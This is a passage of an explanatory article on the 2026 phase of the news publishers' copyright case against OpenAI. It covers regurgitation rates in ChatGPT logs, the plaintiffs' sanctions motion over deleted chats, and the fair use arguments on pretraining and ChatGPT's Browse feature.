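| Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts designed to force copying | Partial copying of under 2.6% of articles, and on average under 4.4% of the text of those |

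The search of 20 million chats is the most direct test of ordinary use. The 24 cases it found amount to 0.00012% of the chats, or about 1,200 per billion. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 800 to 1,800 per billion, even if the sample was perfectly random. At the same rate, the tens of billions of chats OpenAI has stored would contain tens of thousands of cases, though a user would hardly ever see one.

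The plaintiffs' rates are at least as low. The Intercept's rate works out to less than half a chat in 20 million, so the rates probably do not all come from the same count. The Intercept's expert may have searched a larger set, or counted individual answers rather than whole chats. Each rate appears to cover only that publisher's articles, so it is reasonable to add them. Together they come to 0.00014%, close to the figure from OpenAI's expert.

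These numbers support OpenAI's claim that regurgitation is rare across conversations, but they don't measure how often it happens when someone wants an article. Before they had the sample, the plaintiffs estimated that 200 to 1,200 of its chats would involve their work. If they were right, the 24 verbatim cases would be between 2% and 12% of those chats. This calculation is rough, but it shows how much the rate depends on which chats are counted.

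The passages in the logs were also short. OpenAI says the longest verbatim matches were 29 and 43 words, apparently from separate analyses. In one of the complaint's examples, ChatGPT recited 105 words.

In the study of 710 articles, OpenAI's expert generated about 96 outputs per article, or about 68,000 in total, and found no regurgitation. This is good evidence that asking about an article does not normally produce a copy of it, but the sample is too small to confirm a rate as low as the 1.2 cases per million in the logs. At that rate, 68,000 outputs would contain 0.08 cases on average, so finding none would be unsurprising even if copying were ten times as common.

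In the adversarial study, the expert took one article from each of the plaintiffs' 19 outlets and tried about 500 prompts on each. That sample is too small to reveal much about the few articles that a model may have memorized well. The plaintiffs' experts tested on a far larger scale. They used models that OpenAI had not released to the public and API settings unavailable in ChatGPT, so their results, like Exhibit J, are mainly evidence of memorization. Even so, they recovered only fragments of most of the articles that produced any match. The average of 4.4% is 44 words of a 1,000-word article, but a low average is compatible with a model reproducing a few articles at length, such as those in Exhibit J.

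### What the rates leave out

A low rate of copying in the chat logs can mean that the models memorized little, or that OpenAI's safeguards stopped them from repeating what they had memorized. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copies, and its filter blocks some of the copying that still occurs. The 20 million chats probably include some from before the filter and some from after it, so their combined rate can't show which explanation is correct.

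The sample also excludes chats that OpenAI no longer has. According to the plaintiffs, the company erased billions of consumer chats after the Times sued, including those that users had deleted or conducted with chat history turned off. This biases the rate only if copying was more or less common in those chats than in the ones OpenAI kept, which nobody can now check.

Some of the chats that the plaintiffs selected are missing too. The plaintiffs say OpenAI replaced more than a million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Elsewhere they put the total at 10% of the sample, or two million. They argue that the replacements left too few chats that used Browse. If two million missing chats had contained ten times as much copying as the rest, the overall rate would roughly double, to about two in a million. The missing chats are therefore a more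 serious problem for measuring ChatGPT's use of Browse than for the finding that verbatim copying is rare.

The definition of "verbatim" matters more. Since the longest matches were 29 and 43 words, a minimum length of 50 words would have produced no cases. A minimum of eight or ten would pick up common phrases and quotations that many newspapers printed. The experts seem to have counted differently in their forced tests. OpenAI's expert recovered 2.3% of the text of an average article. If the plaintiffs' experts tested all their articles, they recovered only about 0.11% (2.6% × 4.4%), despite using far more prompts. It's unlikely that OpenAI's expert was twenty times better at extracting text, so the two percentages should not be compared directly.

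A search for exact text also misses close paraphrase, such as an answer that follows an article's structure but changes enough words to escape detection. Some of these answers might infringe copyright, while others would only report the same facts. Telling which is which requires comparing each answer with the article, as Stein did with CIR's summaries in 2025.

The copying at the center of the case happened when OpenAI collected articles and trained models on them, so it can't be measured by how often ChatGPT repeats text from articles. OpenAI would need fair use to excuse those copies even if ChatGPT had never repeated a sentence. The rate of repetition is still relevant to that defense, particularly to whether ChatGPT's answers harm the market for the articles.

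### The motion for sanctions

On July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding its ability to search its training data and chats. They focused on Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had submitted five sworn statements and testified for the company. In May 2025, Monaco said OpenAI had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. Wang later found that objections during Monaco's first deposition had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, and ordered a second deposition.

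The plaintiffs say Monaco admitted in that second session, on April 8, 2026, that OpenAI could search its logs and had compiled and de-identified more than 80 million chats. They argue that OpenAI could therefore have looked for their articles before deleting chats each month. Searching a prepared collection is easier than searching the whole compressed archive, which may explain some of OpenAI's earlier statements. That difference does not easily explain Monaco's earlier statements, because he had also ruled out searching data that OpenAI had already decompressed. Most of his testimony is redacted in the public version of the motion, so outsiders cannot check how fully he contradicted himself.

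The plaintiffs want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, although they may use the chats for limited purposes. OpenAI fought to keep most of the sample from the plaintiffs but now cites it as evidence that regurgitation is rare. The plaintiffs also want their legal fees and a finding, binding on the jury, that ChatGPT's logs contain or would have contained "substantial and systematic" use and regurgitation of their work. That finding would be hard to reconcile with their own experts' rates for verbatim copying, though it would also cover answers that draw on articles through Browse.

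OpenAI replied on August 14 that the plaintiffs had based their request on routine practices in heavily litigated cases and had mischaracterized events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Microsoft, which the plaintiffs do not accuse of destroying evidence, warned that sanctions against OpenAI could cause it "spillover prejudice", as quoted in MLex's *Microsoft says sanctioning OpenAI in US copyright suit would spur 'spillover prejudice'* (2026). The motion appears to be undecided, because OpenAI lists its courtroom successes in its running account and the November 25 version mentions no ruling on it.

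## The fair use arguments before the court in 2026

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news plaintiffs each asked Judge Stein for summary judgment. OpenAI wants him to rule that pretraining and Browse are fair use. The plaintiffs want him to reject that defense, but they seek judgment against OpenAI only for collecting articles and training on them. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, they say their claims over Browse and ChatGPT's answers must wait for a ruling on their sanctions motion. Stein can also deny both sides' motions and leave the question to a jury.

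The plaintiffs claim infringement of more than 10.8 million works, about six million of them Times articles dated 1928 to 2024. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' experts found only 6.3 million of the works in its training data. The plaintiffs want damages counted per article rather than per newspaper issue. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages for 6.3 million articles would total about $4.7 billion. OpenAI disputes that method of counting, as well as who owns millions of the articles and whether the owners registered them.

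### The purpose of pretraining

OpenAI argues that journalists wrote the articles for people to read, whereas it copied them to extract language patterns and facts so that its models could write new text. It relies on two June 2025 rulings by federal judges in California, both about books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called this kind of use "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria saw "no serious question" that training was transformative.

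The plaintiffs responded in a brief of October 23, summarized in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They argue that training and Browse share the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers. They cite the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph that the magazine could have used instead. The Court held that a commercial use with the same purpose as the original usually needs further justification. The plaintiffs say OpenAI and Microsoft have none, because the companies' own experts admitted that the models did not need news articles to generalize.

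According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs were confusing pretraining with web browsing, which lets ChatGPT discuss current news. This is a good answer if Stein considers only the purpose of the training copies. If he considers the finished product, the plaintiffs can point out that ChatGPT answers questions about the news, though it also does much else. No federal court has yet found that training a generative model is not transformative. The copyright owners hope to win the first such finding, according to Whitford's *US copyright owners seek fresh take on transformative fair use* (2026).

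Neither California ruling binds Stein, and both are less favorable than OpenAI suggests. In its running account of the case, OpenAI says the two judges found training "protected by fair use". Alsup did, but he refused to excuse Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion. Chhabria ruled for Meta on limited evidence, but wrote that AI developers would generally have to pay for the copyrighted works they use.

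Alsup's distinction between training and piracy also helps explain why the news plaintiffs treat the collection of articles as a separate act of copying. They point to the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research dataset of more than 1.8 million articles whose license barred commercial use. OpenAI says it did not fine-tune GPT-3 (train it further) on the corpus, but that would not rule out other uses of it. OpenAI also says it filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist and did not bypass paywalls.

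### Factual works, copied whole

On the second factor, OpenAI argues that the works are published and highly factual. Its examples are sports results from 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals. These are easy cases for OpenAI because a table of scores contains almost no protectable expression. The plaintiffs' archives also contain reviews, columns and long features, where the writing is a larger part of what readers pay for.

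The plaintiffs emphasize that OpenAI copied entire articles, which ordinarily counts against a defendant on the third factor. OpenAI answers that the amount was reasonable for its purpose, as Alsup and Chhabria both found in cases where entire books were copied. It also argues that its models are designed not to display protected text to the public.

If the models could generalize without news, as the experts admitted, OpenAI will also find it harder to argue that it needed these articles. OpenAI could reply that it needed a broad range of text but no single source. Its brief says it wanted varied text rather than news in particular, which fits its 2024 claim that no single source contributed meaningfully. However, the less the articles contributed, the weaker the justification for copying them without permission.

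### What OpenAI takes from Google Books

OpenAI's most important precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google*, the 2015 Second Circuit decision that approved Google's scanning of books. Stein is bound by that appeals court's rulings. Google had copied whole books so that people could search them and see short "snippets" around their search terms. The court accepted that a snippet might lose an author a sale, for example by giving a reader the one historical date they wanted. But copyright does not protect historical dates, so a sale lost for that reason generally did not count as copyright harm.

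OpenAI disputes the claim that ChatGPT replaces the news by satisfying people's demand for information. It argues that if readers get only facts from ChatGPT, any lost visits are not the kind of harm that copyright law addresses. This is probably its strongest argument, especially since Judge Stein dismissed CIR's claim over factual summaries in 2025.

OpenAI also compares how much text the plaintiffs extracted in its case and in the Google case. The plaintiffs in the Google case obtained 16% of a book from snippets. The news plaintiffs' experts extracted an average of under 4.4% of an article, counting only the few articles that produced any match. The lower figure helps OpenAI, but the comparison is loose. Google deliberately limited what its tool could show, while the 4.4% is an average rather than a limit. Google's tool also directed readers to particular books, while an answer from ChatGPT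 may leave them with no reason to look further.

### Traffic, growth and old articles

OpenAI hired an economist, Avi Goldfarb, to test whether people visited the plaintiffs' websites more or less often after they started using ChatGPT. Using data on individual users, he found no effect for the Times, the Daily News papers or Ziff Davis. He had too little data to do the same for CIR and The Intercept, so he looked at their overall traffic and again found no effect. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' experts criticized this work without producing an analysis of their own.

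Data on individuals is much better evidence than a company's total traffic, which can rise or fall for many reasons. But a study can find no effect because it could not detect a small one, and OpenAI does not say in its public brief how small an effect Goldfarb could have detected. A study of visits also cannot measure lost licensing fees.

OpenAI adds that the Times has record revenue, passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025 and is on course for 15 million by the end of 2027. In *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*, Kint (2026) argues that total growth cannot rule out harm from particular uses of particular works. Kint runs Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade group that supports the plaintiffs, but the point is sound, because the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. The other plaintiffs' results are more mixed. Ziff Davis's revenue rose 3.5%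 in 2025, but in August 2026 the company wrote down the value of its health media business by $54.8 million as advertising revenue fell. Neither figure isolates ChatGPT's effect.

The argument about the articles' age is more persuasive. More than 95% of the Times works in the case were published before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two-thirds were published before 1981. Few people would cancel a Times subscription because a chatbot had been trained on articles from 1975. But the Times can also earn money by licensing its archive, and old articles may be worth a lot to a company that needs large amounts of edited text.

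The plaintiffs argue that because fair use is a defense, OpenAI must show there was no harm to existing or potential markets, and they don't have to prove any loss. Their brief cites internal Microsoft records showing that people clicked through to the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis sites less often from the Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search, though the figures are redacted. The brief also quotes Cloudflare's chief executive as saying that by June 2025 OpenAI crawled 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, compared with 18 for Google.

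Both comparisons are more relevant to web search than to pretraining. The Copilot records concern another company's product, and the crawling ratio counts pages crawled per visitor sent, so it doesn't measure lost visitors.

### Licensing and market dilution

The plaintiffs also say OpenAI deprived them of licensing fees in a market that already exists. OpenAI lists more than 20 publications as partners. In 1994, the Second Circuit counted lost licensing revenue against Texaco, which had photocopied journal articles for its scientists, partly because the company could easily have bought a license.

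The law professor Matthew Sag disputes the comparison in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). He argues that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, that deals made to gain access or avoid lawsuits do not prove a wider market, and that licensing the whole internet is impossible. His first objection exposes a circularity in the plaintiffs' claim, because a missing fee is a loss only if OpenAI owed one, which is what Stein has to decide. OpenAI's agreements also fit the second objection fairly well, because OpenAI described its early ones as covering access to non-public content and the display of current news.

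The plaintiffs' broadest theory, market dilution, comes from *Kadrey*. Judge Chhabria suggested that a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of them copied a protected sentence. The plaintiffs quote his remark that news may be more vulnerable to such flooding than other kinds of writing. They calculate that OpenAI's models could write a million 500-word articles for about $6,800, or less than a cent each. They also describe Prism News, which runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees.

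These figures show that imitation news costs little to produce, but they do not show that it has taken readers from the Times. The plaintiffs must also connect the harm to OpenAI's copying of their articles. If a model trained on other text could write the same stories as cheaply, as the experts' admission suggests it might, the copying made little difference to the harm.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on September 1, argues against Chhabria's theory. It contends that competition counts only if a new work is substantially similar to the original. Its example is Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. Under Chhabria's reasoning, the filing argues, she would have owed Hemingway something for every piece she published. But Chhabria was concerned about scale, and one novelist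 who learns from Hemingway cannot produce a million competing stories for a few thousand dollars.

### Browse

Browse makes new copies of articles after training is over. OpenAI's brief traces the question "when does MoMA open today":

1. ChatGPT turns the question into a search query, adding details such as the city and the date.
2. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, returns links with short snippets of text.
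3. ChatGPT decides which pages look relevant and requests their content.
4. Browse picks out an excerpt from each page, and the model combines the facts into an answer with links to its sources.

OpenAI says more than 96% of the copies the plaintiffs complain about were only Bing snippets from the second step. It compares the rest to Google's scans, arguing that users never see these copies and that they were made to extract facts, which nobody owns. It adds that the model limits how many words from one source can appear in an answer.

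The plaintiffs object to the copying in the third step as well as to the answer, so OpenAI needs a defense even when ChatGPT reports only facts. They say Browse does the same job as a newspaper. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that their motion quotes Microsoft's lead counsel on the advantage of chatbots, which "are actually designed to answer your question" instead of listing links. The age of the archive does not help OpenAI here, because people use Browse for current information, as in an exchange in OpenAI's own brief about when Hurricane Helene would make landfall.

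OpenAI's fallback argument is that the publishers gave permission by not refusing it. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT-User, the agent that fetches pages for Browse, would obey robots.txt, the file that gives crawlers a website's instructions. Times employees discussed the announcement on April 1, but the paper did not block the agent until nearly a year later. In April 2024, it also set its servers to refuse the agent's requests. The August 2023 block that OpenAI cited in its first blog post covered a different crawler, which collects training data.

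OpenAI relies on older rulings from Nevada and Pennsylvania that treated a website owner's silence as consent to search engines. In 2013, a judge on Stein's court rejected a similar argument from Meltwater, a news-monitoring service that the Associated Press had sued. OpenAI says that Meltwater offered no expert evidence about robots.txt, and that OpenAI's separate agents let publishers refuse one use and allow another.

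The plaintiffs answer that copyright is not an "opt out" regime, and that they objected through their terms of use, blocks and lawsuits. The Times sued in December 2023, months before it blocked ChatGPT-User, and during those months OpenAI could hardly infer consent from a company that was suing it. OpenAI's consent argument is also weak for the Bing snippets. Microsoft's crawler builds the Bing index, so if a publisher blocked only ChatGPT-User, its text could still have appeared in the results.

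### Why the two uses could come out differently

Courts judge each use separately, so Stein could find that training was fair use and Browse was not. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, asked him on October 29 to take roughly that view. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports the foundation's position that training was likely fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. Wikimedia has an interest in the outcome because Wikipedia's license requires anyone who reuses its text to give credit and share the result on the same terms.

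The distinction between training and Browse makes sense because training draws general patterns from billions of pages, and a single article usually has little effect on the model. Browse selects a particular article because it answers the user's question, which is often why someone would have read it. But Browse also has safeguards that training lacks, since it links to its sources, uses excerpts and can leave out any site that objects. A judge who cared most about those safeguards might find Browse easier to defend than training.

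### The government and the outside briefs

The U.S. Department of Justice supports OpenAI only on training. It said that some outputs might not be transformative, but that this should not affect the analysis of training. It also made the policy argument that mandatory licensing would weaken American AI companies against foreign rivals and favor the few firms rich enough to pay. Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* explains that such a statement does not bind the court.

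The publishers told Stein on September 28 that the Justice Department's fair-use statement deserved "no weight at all", according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). They were right that the department filed it before seeing the parties' evidence. But they overstated their claims that it ignored the Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training and departed from a White House framework that encourages licensing. In a footnote, the department criticized the report's view of market dilution. The framework also says that training on copyrighted material does not break the law.

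OpenAI won a smaller dispute that autumn. On September 23, it asked the court to strike a study that it said plaintiffs' lawyers had paid for without disclosing the payment. OpenAI reports that the court granted the motion on October 6 and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study. It calls the study "key" but does not identify it or the lawyers involved.

*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6. Those backing the plaintiffs included the News/Media Alliance, ProPublica and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures backed OpenAI and Microsoft. Most of the briefs favor the copyright owners, according to *Majority of 'In Re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation' Amicus Briefs* (Harfield,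 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which filed one of them.

OpenAI's October 30 post, "Fair use benefits everyone", does not mention this opposition. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, found that the post quoted 20 filings in favor of fair use and none for the plaintiffs. OpenAI said that these were only "some" of the submissions and that the rest were on the public docket. The post left out Wikimedia, which agrees with OpenAI about training but not about Browse. It quoted Sag, who formally supported neither side. Sag calls the training highly transformative but accepts that some indirect substitution could count as market harm and that how a company obtained its data may matter.

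Stein does not appear to have held a hearing on these motions or ruled on them. OpenAI and Microsoft have both requested oral argument. In the authors' parallel case, also before Stein, both sides have finished their written arguments and the court's next step is to schedule a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (November 24, 2026).
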